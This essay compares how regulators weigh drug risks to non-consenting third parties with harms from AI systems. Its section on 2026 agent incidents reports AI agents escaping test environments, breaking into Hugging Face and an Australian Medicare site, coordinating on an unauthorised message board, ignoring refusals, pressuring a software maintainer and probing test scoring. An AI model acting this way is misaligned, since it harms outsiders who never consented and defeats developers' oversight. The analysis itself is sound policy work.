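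The FDA brought natalizumab back because patients thought its benefits were worth the risks to their own health. Patients who took Opana ER as directed, swallowing one tablet every 12 hours, instead lost access to it because it was harming other people, though it hadn't become more dangerous for them. The decision was probably right, since similar painkillers were available and the infections were serious and spreading. It shows that a patient's informed consent isn't enough to decide whether a drug should be on sale.

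Most of the people infected had used the drug themselves, so they were not third parties in the strict sense. Konnoth says that opioid addiction "does not involve third parties", and that someone who steals drugs from a pharmacy isn't one either. A man who injects a stolen tablet has chosen to do something dangerous, which partly supports Konnoth's view, but he hasn't given informed consent, and addiction may have left him with little power to refuse. Other people had even less choice, including anyone who caught HIV from a partner who injected the drug. A child who swallows a tablet hasn't chosen anything, and Konnoth treats children as third parties when he discusses packaging.

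### How the FDA counts harm to other people

FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), a draft guidance for drug companies, describes how the agency would weigh the benefits and risks of a new opioid painkiller. The agency would consider the usual questions about patients who take the drug as labelled. Because people misuse opioids so widely, it would also consider risks to the wider public, sometimes called "second-order effects". These include misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among "nonpatients", such as children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home.

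Under the draft guidance, the FDA asks whether a tablet's size, colour, flavour or packaging makes a child more likely to swallow it. A bright pink tablet that looks like a sweet therefore has a worse balance of benefits and risks than a plain one that relieves pain equally well, though the FDA would have no reason to prefer either if it considered only patients who follow the label. The FDA also asks whether an opioid skin patch still contains a lot of the drug when the patient throws it away. Reflecting the lesson of Opana ER, the agency says it will consider whether a tablet that is hard to snort might lead people to inject it, and whether dissolving it takes so much liquid that they will share equipment.

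Trials can't provide all the evidence for these judgements. The FDA suggests that companies use surveys, emergency department records and calls to poison centres, as well as less conventional sources such as internet forums and police data, to learn how people misuse similar drugs.

Regulators can consider these harms and still approve a drug. In 2012 the FDA's advisers voted 11 to 2 against Zohydro ER, a slow-release opioid, because they feared that people would misuse it, although they accepted that it met the agency's standards for safety and efficacy. The FDA approved it anyway in 2013, saying that its benefits outweighed its risks for patients who were "properly, thoughtfully and carefully prescribed" it. Massachusetts tried to ban the drug, but a federal court blocked the order. Both sides agreed that misuse was a danger but disagreed about how much the danger to other people should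 count against the relief of patients in pain.

Sometimes the FDA can reduce the conflict by controlling where a drug goes. In 2018 it considered Dsuvia, a very strong opioid tablet that dissolves under the tongue, which the US military wanted for wounded soldiers who couldn't be given a drip. This time the agency explicitly asked its advisers about the public health risks, and they supported approval by 10 votes to 3. The FDA approved the tablet for use only in certified medical settings. Patients therefore can't take the tablets home, where a child might find them, but critics worried that hospital staff might steal them.

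### The legal doubt

The FDA's power to count these harms is less clear than its guidance might suggest. Peter Lurie, president of the consumer group CSPI, points out that the legal test for approval technically covers only the use on the label. No label recommends crushing and injecting a tablet or leaving it within a toddler's reach, so on a narrow reading of the law, the FDA should ignore the harm these acts cause.

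Zettler, Riley and Kesselheim (2018) argue in *Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation* that the existing statute already allows the FDA to take a broader approach when it approves or withdraws a drug. Congress partly settled the matter that year in the SUPPORT Act, a law on the opioid crisis. The Act expressly recognised that the FDA may consider misuse and abuse when it weighs the risks and benefits of controlled substances, the drugs whose supply the law restricts because people may abuse them.

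That leaves at least two gaps. A two-year-old who swallows a tablet has not obviously "misused" it, although it would be odd for the law to cover an adult who steals a drug but not the child. The SUPPORT Act also doesn't cover drugs that harm outsiders but aren't controlled substances, such as antibiotics. Lurie welcomed signs that the FDA would consider risks like these more often. Tobacco law already requires the agency to consider the whole population, so when it reviews an e-cigarette, it must weigh the benefit to adults trying to quit smoking against the risk that teenagers will become addicted.

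The FDA also thinks it can't require a new opioid to be safer than those already on sale. It can compare the drug's effect on public health with that of existing painkillers, but it can approve a drug that is no better. Bills introduced in Congress in 2022 would have let the agency reject an opioid that offered no significant advantage. Without that power, the FDA may have to approve one that is no worse than the others, even if patients hardly need it and it gives people one more drug to misuse.

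Brillient's experts, including Zettler, urged the FDA to finalise the guidance and suggested that clearer rules might have helped the agency act sooner on Opana ER. More than three years later, the FDA's website still lists its *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (May 2026) as a draft that is "not for implementation". Even final guidance wouldn't bind the agency, which has already been counting these harms without it. But a company can't be sure how much weight the agency will give them.

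In *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry Entitled "Opioid Analgesic Drugs"*, the consumer group Public Citizen calls the draft "woefully inadequate" because it lists general factors that the FDA will consider without telling companies what specific evidence to supply. Brillient's experts were much less critical of the FDA but agreed that the draft gave too little detail on how to measure harm to the public. This is a serious weakness because if a company has to show precisely how much pain a drug relieves but can describe the danger to children in general terms, the benefits are likely to seem better established than the risks.

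### Antibiotics, polio vaccine, testosterone gel and drugs in pregnancy

An antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria in a patient, and any resistant ones survive and multiply. They may then infect someone who has never taken the drug. In 2019 the CDC estimated that resistant infections killed more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. Since 2003 the FDA has required antibiotic labels to tell doctors to use the drugs only for infections proven or strongly suspected to be bacterial. This requirement is mild given the number of deaths, but a ban would kill far more people, and resistance builds up from millions of separate prescriptions, most of them reasonable.

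Konnoth uses antibiotics to explain why the duty to protect strangers falls on institutions. A patient with pneumonia owes something to her flatmate, but it is less clear what she owes someone not yet born who will one day catch a resistant infection. Few people would expect her to refuse treatment for that person's sake. A public agency can consider the interests of future strangers because it makes decisions for everyone.

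The oral polio vaccine contains a live but weakened virus. A vaccinated child sheds it for several weeks, and other people can catch it, which usually makes them immune too. Very rarely, the virus regains its strength and paralyses the vaccinated child or an unvaccinated person nearby. In the United States, there was about one case of paralysis for every 2.4 million doses distributed. This risk was tiny compared with that of polio until vaccination had nearly eliminated the disease. In the 1980s and 1990s, the vaccine caused almost all the polio that Americans caught.

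In 1997 the United States began replacing the oral vaccine with an injected one made from killed virus, which can't spread, and by 2000 it had stopped using the oral vaccine. Many poorer countries still use it because it is cheap, easy to give and better at stopping outbreaks. Where few people are vaccinated, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can circulate long enough to become dangerous. In 2022 a virus descended from the oral vaccine paralysed an unvaccinated man in Rockland County, New York, who may never have met anyone who had received that vaccine, since the country hadn't used it for more than 20 years.

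Men with low testosterone rub testosterone gel into their skin, and it can rub off on a child they pick up. By the end of 2008, the FDA had received eight reports of children affected this way, aged from nine months to five years. Some had enlarged genitals or early pubic hair, and some were unusually aggressive. Most of the symptoms faded once the contact stopped, but some did not. In 2009 the FDA required its strongest type of label warning and told men to wash their hands and cover the treated skin. The children's safety depends on whether the men follow this advice.

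Some drugs injure a fetus. Valproate controls epilepsy, but about one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb has a major birth defect, and three or four in ten have developmental problems. In 2018 the British regulator barred doctors from prescribing it to women and girls who could become pregnant unless the patient was on a pregnancy prevention programme, which includes effective contraception and a risk form that she signs each year. The form records the patient's consent. People disagree about whether a fetus can be wronged, but a child later born with a disability certainly has an interest in the decision. Refusing the drug isn't always safer for the child, because a severe seizure can also harm a fetus.

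In all four cases the regulator responded without asking the people at risk. A toddler can't consent to testosterone exposure, and nobody could identify in advance who would catch a resistant infection. Regulators relied on warnings, restrictions and safer products. Where the patient and the third party live together, regulators also relied on the patient to be careful.

### Bystanders in research

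Research on patients is more closely supervised than ordinary treatment, but in the United States it often doesn't protect other people any better. The federal rules define a human subject, roughly, as someone a researcher interacts with or collects identifiable private information about. The ethics board has to find that the risks to these subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the value of the knowledge. The rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and don't require their consent.

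Some studies of possible HIV cures ask participants to stop taking their medicine so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. Participants can then become infectious again, and doctors have reported cases in which a participant infected a sexual partner. The participants had read a long form and agreed to the risks, but their partners may not have known that the study existed.

The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch argues that bystanders and participants are moral equals. Research rules normally allow only minimal risk to participants who can't consent, with a few exceptions. A bystander who hasn't consented is in a similar position, so there should be a good reason if the rules allow researchers to expose her to more risk.

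Suppose a study gives a live vaccine to a healthy four-year-old who is unlikely to benefit from it. The ethics board would normally insist that the risk to him be minimal. His baby sister isn't in the study, but she could catch the vaccine virus from him, and it might be more dangerous to her because she is younger. If the board follows only the written rules, it can review his risk carefully without considering hers. It is hard to see why his safety should matter more than hers because a parent signed a consent form for him.

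One reply is that researchers use participants in a way they don't use bystanders. They give the boy the vaccine to learn from what happens to him, while any harm to his sister is an unwanted side effect. Participants also trust researchers much as patients trust a doctor. These are good reasons for researchers to owe participants some extra duties, such as medical care during the study, but they don't explain why the sister's risk should have no limit of its own.

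However, moral equality doesn't determine what the limit should be. The rules could hold the risk to bystanders at the minimal level, or they could allow any reasonable risk to both groups. The first option would be stricter than much of ordinary life. For example, an ambulance with its siren on creates more than a trivial risk for pedestrians, and almost everyone accepts it. But the second would weaken a protection that exists because researchers have abused people who couldn't refuse.

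There is also a case against asking ethics boards to weigh risks to people outside a study. Boards exist to stop researchers from exploiting the people they recruit, and their members may not know how to estimate the spread of a virus through a town. It is unclear where their responsibility would end. If a new weight-loss drug works, restaurants may lose customers, and it would be absurd for a board to consider those losses. The rules already tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. Other bodies, such as the committees that review work with genetically modified organisms, cover some of the dangers, and a bystander can sue a careless researcher.

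The worry about where to stop is real, but a board could address it by considering only the physical risks that the study itself creates for other people, and leaving out the effects of whatever it discovers. It could then ask about the baby sister and ignore the restaurants. Boards that lack expertise can already consult a specialist. Being able to sue doesn't help much, because people can sue only after someone has been hurt, and the HIV-positive partner may never find out that a study was involved. On balance, boards seem well placed to check for these risks, because they see the study's plan before it starts and can ask for changes.

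### Trials that infect people on purpose

In a deliberate-infection trial, also called a human challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers with a disease to study it or to test a vaccine. The danger to bystanders is hard to overlook because researchers cause the infections on purpose. To protect others, they usually isolate the volunteers until they are no longer infectious.

In 2021 researchers in London put the virus that causes COVID-19 into the noses of 36 healthy young adults, and about half became infected. The volunteers lived in single rooms on a hospital ward with controlled airflow for at least two weeks, and had to pass tests for the virus before going home. None became seriously ill. The volunteers' consent justified the risk to themselves, and isolation kept the risk to other people low enough that the researchers didn't need consent from everyone the volunteers might have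 met.

In 2017, polio researchers went further by housing trial participants in a temporary village that the University of Antwerp built out of shipping containers. The trial tested an oral vaccine redesigned so that its virus would be less likely to regain its strength and cause outbreaks like those described above. Nobody had given it to a person before, and a mistake could have released a new strain of polio. Thirty vaccinated adults lived in the village in two groups, for four weeks each, so that they could shed the virus without exposing the city. The redesigned vaccine is now used to fight outbreaks. The study wasn't a challenge trial in the usual sense, but it isolated participants for the same reason, to protect bystanders from infection.

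Isolation works less well when an infection lasts a long time or spreads in ways that are hard to control. Zika is mild in most adults but can cause severe brain damage in a fetus, and it spreads through sex as well as through mosquitoes. In 2017 an ethics panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that a Zika challenge trial wasn't yet justified, largely because of the danger to sexual partners and their future children. Volunteers could have consented to a few days of fever and rash, but not on behalf of a partner's fetus. Nobody knew for certain how long they would remain infectious. Researchers later infected volunteers with Zika and kept them in a clinic during the early part of the infection.

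For less dangerous infections, researchers may let volunteers go home. They can exclude people who handle food or live with a baby or a frail relative, and test volunteers until the infection clears. Some also inform household members, offer them tests, or ask for their consent. Researchers can reasonably ask household members because there are only a few of them and their address is known. If one refuses, the volunteer can stay elsewhere or drop out.

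Consent works here only because the group is so small. Researchers can't ask everyone who sits next to the volunteer on a train, and if every passenger could veto the study, no study would take place. So they have to make the risk to passengers very low and ask for consent only from the few people who face a higher risk.

### How different drugs and AI really are

Drugs also harm people who never agreed to the risk. The FDA allows opioids to be sold knowing that some children will swallow them, and it doesn't ask the children or their parents for consent. Harm to people who haven't consented therefore doesn't distinguish AI from drugs. An AI developer doesn't have to show that everyone affected has agreed, since no drug could meet that standard either.

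For most drugs, the patient bears nearly all the risk, and a drug such as natalizumab poses almost none to anyone else. Opioids and antibiotics are unusual because they can also harm other people, and regulators have had to adapt to them. But an AI agent that sends emails, moves money and runs code on other people's computers puts outsiders at risk in ordinary use, and the user may lose nothing when it goes wrong.

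Drugs also tend to reach outsiders by a route that someone can block. A better bottle cap helps keep tablets from a child, and a father who applies testosterone to his skin can wear a shirt so that it doesn't rub off on his child. An AI agent, however, can act directly on a stranger whom neither its user nor its developer has thought of. Isolation can help during testing, as it does in a challenge trial, but it can also fail, as it did when agents that were supposed to be contained broke into Hugging Face.

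These are differences of degree, as antibiotics show. Resistant bacteria spread across borders and harm people whom nobody could have identified in advance, and no precaution by the patient fully prevents this. They kill tens of thousands of people a year. Society accepts this risk because antibiotics save so many lives, including those of many people who will one day be exposed to resistant bacteria. Almost everyone is both a potential patient and a potential victim. AI developers could make a similar argument if the people at risk from their systems also shared widely in the benefits, but they would have to show that this was true.

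The more important difference may be that a public body that doesn't sell the drug considers the risk to third parties before the drug goes on sale. When the FDA reviews a new opioid, it asks how many children might swallow it, and it can refuse approval or demand better packaging. This gives third parties some protection, despite the FDA's imprecise methods and incomplete legal powers, but it isn't the same as consent. A regulator that adds up benefits and harms could still approve a drug that relieves a million people's pain and kills ten children, and the children's parents could fairly ask why their children should have borne that harm.

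## Who is harmed when AI systems go wrong

If AI systems mostly injured the people who chose to use them, developers could use much of the argument for accepting a drug's risks. A common claim is that most of the harm instead falls on people who never used the system. This is well supported for some kinds of AI, but nobody has counted the victims well enough to show that it holds for AI as a whole. The victims include users, people whom a user targets, the public at large, and strangers harmed incidentally by an AI agent. These groups differ in what they stood to gain and in what, if anything, they had agreed to.

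### People harmed by the AI they use

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and say the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family. The company denies responsibility. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet.

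These people used a chatbot in the hope of gaining something, such as company, advice or help with schoolwork. In that respect they were like patients, but they probably knew far less about the risk than a patient does. Even professionals can be unaware of the risk. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce and said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make things up. Her mistake also affected the divorcing couple, who may never have used the chatbot.

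Cars with driver-assistance software harm their users too. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes among the incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system and a user was hurt. In one, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Indiana and killed a passenger. She had presumably agreed to the journey, but the driver decided to use Autopilot. If a firefighter had been standing behind the truck, he would have had no say in either decision.

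### What terms of service can bind

Most people who use a chatbot have accepted the company's terms of service. If accepting them amounted to informed consent, harm to users would be easier to justify.

Terms of service can let a company close the account of someone who breaks the rules, and they often send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They can also warn users not to rely on a chatbot's answers. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. In its reply to the Raines' lawsuit, the company argued that Adam Raine had broken these terms.

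Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is weak evidence of consent to its risks. A patient starting natalizumab under the 2006 restrictions heard roughly how likely the brain infection was and discussed it with a doctor. A person opening a chatbot account accepts a long legal document that few people read. It covers the company's rights in detail but not how often conversations with the chatbot end badly, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Users have some power to refuse because they can close their accounts, but an employee whose firm has switched to an AI system may not feel free to refuse.

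In English and American law, a child can usually back out of a contract, because children may not be able to judge what they are agreeing to. User agreements are therefore weakest for children, whose deaths have caused the most alarm. The law also limits what adults can sign away. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using its terms to escape liability for a death or injury that its negligence causes.

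A contract normally binds only the people who make it. Suppose a man uses an AI voice generator to imitate his neighbour's daughter and asks the neighbour for bail money. He has probably promised the company that he won't impersonate anyone, so the company can close his account. The neighbour has no agreement with the company, so she hasn't accepted a risk of fraud or agreed to arbitration, and the man's promise protects her only if the company enforces it.

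The same is true when the user means no harm. Someone who asks an AI agent to rearrange a holiday can accept the risk that it will waste some of her money, but she can't accept for another guest the risk that it will cancel his hotel room. Developers sometimes require business customers to cover the cost if an outsider sues. That settles which company pays, but the outsider still hasn't agreed to the risk.

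### People on whom someone else uses AI

Some users deliberately hurt people with AI, and Richards and colleagues describe several cases. Over 18 months, scammers used AI-generated pictures to persuade a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt, and she sent them $850,000, supposedly for his kidney treatment. Two Canadians received a call from a man who used an AI copy of their son's voice to ask for legal fees. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, someone used an app to turn ordinary photographs of young girls into fake nudes, which then circulated. Girls at a high school in New Jersey reported the same thing in 2023.

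The decorator transferred the money herself, but her agreement was invalid because she was deceived, and she never agreed to be targeted with AI-generated pictures. The girls in Almendralejo had no chance to agree or refuse. A company hacked by a criminal using AI is in much the same position. In each case the person using the AI gains from the victim's loss.

A regulator weighing the benefits and risks of AI voice generators shouldn't count a scammer's takings as a benefit. But people who have lost their voices to illness can use similar software to speak, so the interests of honest users conflict with those of scam victims. Opioids create a similar conflict between patients in pain and people harmed by stolen tablets. One difference is that many people who misuse opioids mainly endanger themselves, while a scammer always endangers someone else.

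Victims of misuse often can't find out which company's software the culprit used. Richards and colleagues could identify neither a developer nor a deployer in 9.4 per cent of the incidents they studied, and 80 per cent of those involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings). Allmendinger and colleagues studied a much larger collection and found no company named in 1,706 of 3,828 cases of misuse (about 45 per cent).

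Organisations also use AI on people without meaning to harm them. In Chicago, an innocent man spent nearly a year in jail after prosecutors relied on recordings from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by its sound. They eventually dropped the case for lack of evidence. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The police hoped to gain from these systems. The people they wrongly arrested might have gained a little from lower crime, but they couldn't opt out, and that small benefit doesn't make up for a false arrest or nearly a year in jail.

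### Harm to society

Allmendinger and colleagues report that changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The outlets lost income, and their readers saw less independent news. In 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief fall in American share prices. Several magazines closed their online submission pages because they were receiving so many poor stories written by AI.

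Some of the people harmed in these ways are also users. A translator may use AI to work faster and then lose clients because they can use it themselves. Accepting the terms for her own use doesn't mean she has agreed to the effects of other people's use.

It isn't obvious that a worker who loses her job to AI needed to agree to its use. A new bakery can put an old one out of business, and few people think it should have asked the old baker's permission. Governments usually respond to losses of this kind with unemployment benefits and retraining. The loss of trust in recordings is different, because it doesn't come from offering customers something better. If convincing fakes are common, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake, and voters who have never used AI lose a way of finding out the truth.

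Harm to society is also the risk that companies are least likely to disclose. Companies listed on American stock markets must disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, before and after each incident, to see whether the companies had disclosed that type of risk. The companies had disclosed it for 67 per cent of the incidents in which a system failed, made an error or came under attack, but for only 2 per cent of those involving disinformation, damage to the supply of information or concentration of power.

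This is probably because an injured driver can sue a carmaker, while no particular person can sue over a less informed public. That second risk then costs the company nothing and doesn't appear in its filings. Even when the companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose type of risk appeared in a filing, the relevant passages named only the company as the party that would suffer, for example through fines or lost revenue. The study covers only companies that file with the American securities regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI and other private firms.

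### What the incident counts show

Three public databases collect most of the evidence about harm from AI. Volunteers and editors run the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC, which both rely mainly on news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories automatically. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, while the OECD distinguishes incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it plausibly could.

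Li and colleagues come closest to counting harmed users and non-users separately. They studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers read the reports on each incident and recorded up to two groups that it had harmed. Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system. The most common type of harm, which included impersonation, affected non-users in all but one case. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents. Users were most often harmed because the system had made something up.

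Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI get the benefits at relatively little risk to themselves, while people who didn't choose it bear most of the harm. The argument for accepting a drug's risks assumes that the person taking it agreed to those risks and stood to benefit. If Li and colleagues are right, neither is true of most people harmed by generative AI.

But an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents, by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, found the opposite, that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI and theirs covered generative AI, which is especially useful for impersonating people. That is plausible, and a study of speech generators also found that most of the harm fell on people who hadn't used them. But some of the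 difference may come from the methods, since De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the reports, while Li and colleagues did it by hand.

The results of Richards and colleagues are less lopsided. They sorted the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 by the groups harmed, and one incident could harm several. They found harm to users in 35 per cent of incidents, so by their count about 65 per cent harmed no user. They found harm to "the public", meaning people going about ordinary life in ways they can't avoid, such as walking down a street, crossing a border or falling for a scam, in 39 per cent. Vulnerable people, such as children and the poor, were harmed in 34 per cent.

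These results depend on who counts as a user. Richards and colleagues count someone as a user if TikTok's recommendation system shows him false stories about a war. Someone harmed by another person's AI-generated video on the same site may instead count as a "participant", a category for people who run into an AI system while doing something else. Another researcher could reasonably call both of them users, or neither.

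Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three databases and removed duplicates to make the largest collection, with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They recorded whether the victim was an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, but not whether the victim had used the system. A suicidal user and a girl in a deepfake are both recorded as individuals, so the collection doesn't show how many incidents harmed outsiders. The number must be large, though, because they classed 43 per cent of the incidents as malicious misuse, and the user is usually the culprit in those.

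Someone could probably produce a better count from existing records. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for ranking AI harms by severity, uses AIAAIC data that already separate users from workers, the general public and "subjects", meaning people on whom others use a system. But the new count would have the same biases as the records.

The main bias is that reporters write about surprising and dramatic events. Deepfakes of celebrities make good stories, so they are probably overrepresented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that the reports favour sudden harms that journalists can describe and courts can act on over slow or private ones. If a lonely teenager gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers a chatbot, newspapers are unlikely to report it. Li and colleagues accept that slow harms like dependence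 and the loss of critical thinking may fall largely on users, so the databases may exaggerate the share of harm that falls on outsiders.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. A woman may never learn that software rejected her job application, and a small business may not know that the person who broke into its accounts used AI. Most reports in the AI Incident Database are in English, and a few people submitted a large share of them. The companies involved reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents in the sample.

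Even an unbiased count of AI incidents would treat a suicide and a rude reply as one incident each. It also wouldn't show the risk to a user or a bystander, which depends on how many people are exposed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests treating reported counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

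The evidence shows at most that reported harm from generative AI falls mainly on people who didn't use it. It is unknown whether this is true of AI in general or of unreported harm. Whatever the exact share, thousands of people have been hurt by systems they never chose to use, and other people's consent, however many give it, can't justify the risk to them.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the cases so far, someone was using the system on purpose, with good or bad intentions. In 2026, AI agents harmed several organisations without being told to.

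In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models internally when the agents got out of the test environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary, attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. METR, an AI safety group that evaluates models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

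At first the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Neither aim included harming Hugging Face, but this made little difference to the company, which had to deal with an unidentified intruder.

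Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. So the victim had noticed and responded to the attack before the developer knew what its agents had done.

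Hugging Face may not have been the only victim. OpenAI's technical report says its agents also entered other third parties' systems and that the company had missed warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. An organisation that suspects an intrusion in June therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI chooses to tell it. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

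In one such intrusion, early on 19 June local time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It retrieved public and non-public material, including aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

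Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, but it didn't notify anyone in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox where the public can report security problems. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

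That was 92 days after the breach, and OpenAI had taken 83 of those days to send its email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it needed the time between discovery and notification to check the facts. The government didn't rush to tell the public either. On 18 September the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

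The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", which seems fair. But a man who lets himself into a stranger's house, reads some papers and leaves has done something wrong, even if he breaks nothing. The website had refused some of the agent's requests, and Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Informed consent requires the power to refuse, and here refusing didn't stop the agent.

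Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed similar problems in July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up wrongly, the earliest of them in April. One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 computer systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

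The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). One of the people affected was a real person who maintains open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. An agent had put pressure on this person. So the problem isn't confined to companies racing to release a product.

A rate measured in 122 runs may not apply to other tests, but developers run so many tests that even a very low rate could matter. OpenAI's review of past misbehaviour covered billions of runs. If one run in 100 million affected an outsider, a billion runs would affect ten outsiders.

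Developers gained from all these tests by learning what their models could do. The public may gain too if the results make later models safer. The organisations that were broken into gained little beyond learning of weaknesses in their own security, which a tester they had hired could have found. They hadn't agreed to take part, and the tests had no users who could have agreed to anything on their behalf.

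### Harm before anything goes on sale

Approval before sale protects people from products, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, so its developer might never have submitted it for approval. The Australian website was breached during an internal test. A regulator that examined models only when companies wanted to sell them would have acted too late to prevent either incident.

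Requiring approval before sale could even make such incidents more common. To decide whether an agent is safe, a regulator needs evidence of what it does when it has the chance to cause harm, and most of that evidence comes from tests. A stricter standard of proof requires developers to run more tests. If the tests themselves put outsiders at risk, running more of them exposes more outsiders, unless the tests also become safer.

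Drug regulation deals with this by starting before a drug is sold. In the United States, a company must send its plans to the FDA and normally wait 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people. Most of the risk then falls on volunteers who have agreed to it. OpenAI couldn't have asked for Hugging Face's consent in advance, because it didn't know its agents would go there.

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a closer comparison. An escaped virus can infect someone who has never heard of the laboratory, whether or not the research leads to a vaccine. The United States therefore inspects laboratories that keep certain pathogens and requires them to register first. A similar rule for AI would apply when a developer started to train or test a sufficiently capable agent, and would mainly concern containment. The benefits and risks of the finished product would be assessed separately.

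The problem is also older than AI agents. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. She was not knowingly taking part in any study, but regulators had accepted that testing on public roads would put pedestrians at some risk.

Approval before sale is still useful. Most of the incidents in the databases involve products that were already available, such as chatbots, image generators and cars, and a regulator could have examined many of them before release. A test that reveals dangerous behaviour before release has also done part of its job, as has a trial that shows a drug is toxic. OpenAI learned a great deal about its models from the Hugging Face attack before anyone outside the company could use them, but Hugging Face bore some of the harm.

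An approval system would also need rules for disclosing incidents. A company running a drug trial in the United States must report a serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 days of establishing that the drug may have caused it, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency about a breach it had already documented. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It may be unclear whether this exemption covers an agent that is supposed to stay inside a developer's computers but gets out.

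## Whether a whole population can consent

A developer can foresee that a capable agent may harm somebody, even if the developer can't tell whom. If it can't ask the people who will be harmed for consent, perhaps it or a government could ask everybody.

Engineers, planners and business ethicists have also tried to borrow informed consent from medicine, for decisions about factories, roads and power lines. In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that these attempts had failed because informed consent doesn't suit decisions that affect people as a group. One problem is that it is hard to say who belongs to the group. A surgeon knows who the patient is, but a company planning a chemical plant doesn't know exactly whom its fumes would reach, since that depends on the wind and on who moves to the area later. An AI agent with internet access could affect almost anyone.

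### The veto problem

A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation. If everyone affected by a new power station could refuse it in the same way, any one of them could stop it for all the others.

Suppose a project is so safe and so useful that 99.9 per cent of people would accept it, and each person decides independently. The chance that everyone accepts is:

Chance that all agree = (chance that one person agrees)^(number of people)

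If each person is 99.9 per cent likely to accept a risk and decides independently, the chance that everyone accepts is 99 per cent for ten people, 37 per cent for 1,000, and about 0.005 per cent, or one in 22,000, for 10,000. On average, ten of the 10,000 would refuse. For an even chance of unanimity among 10,000 people, each would need to be about 99.993 per cent likely to accept.

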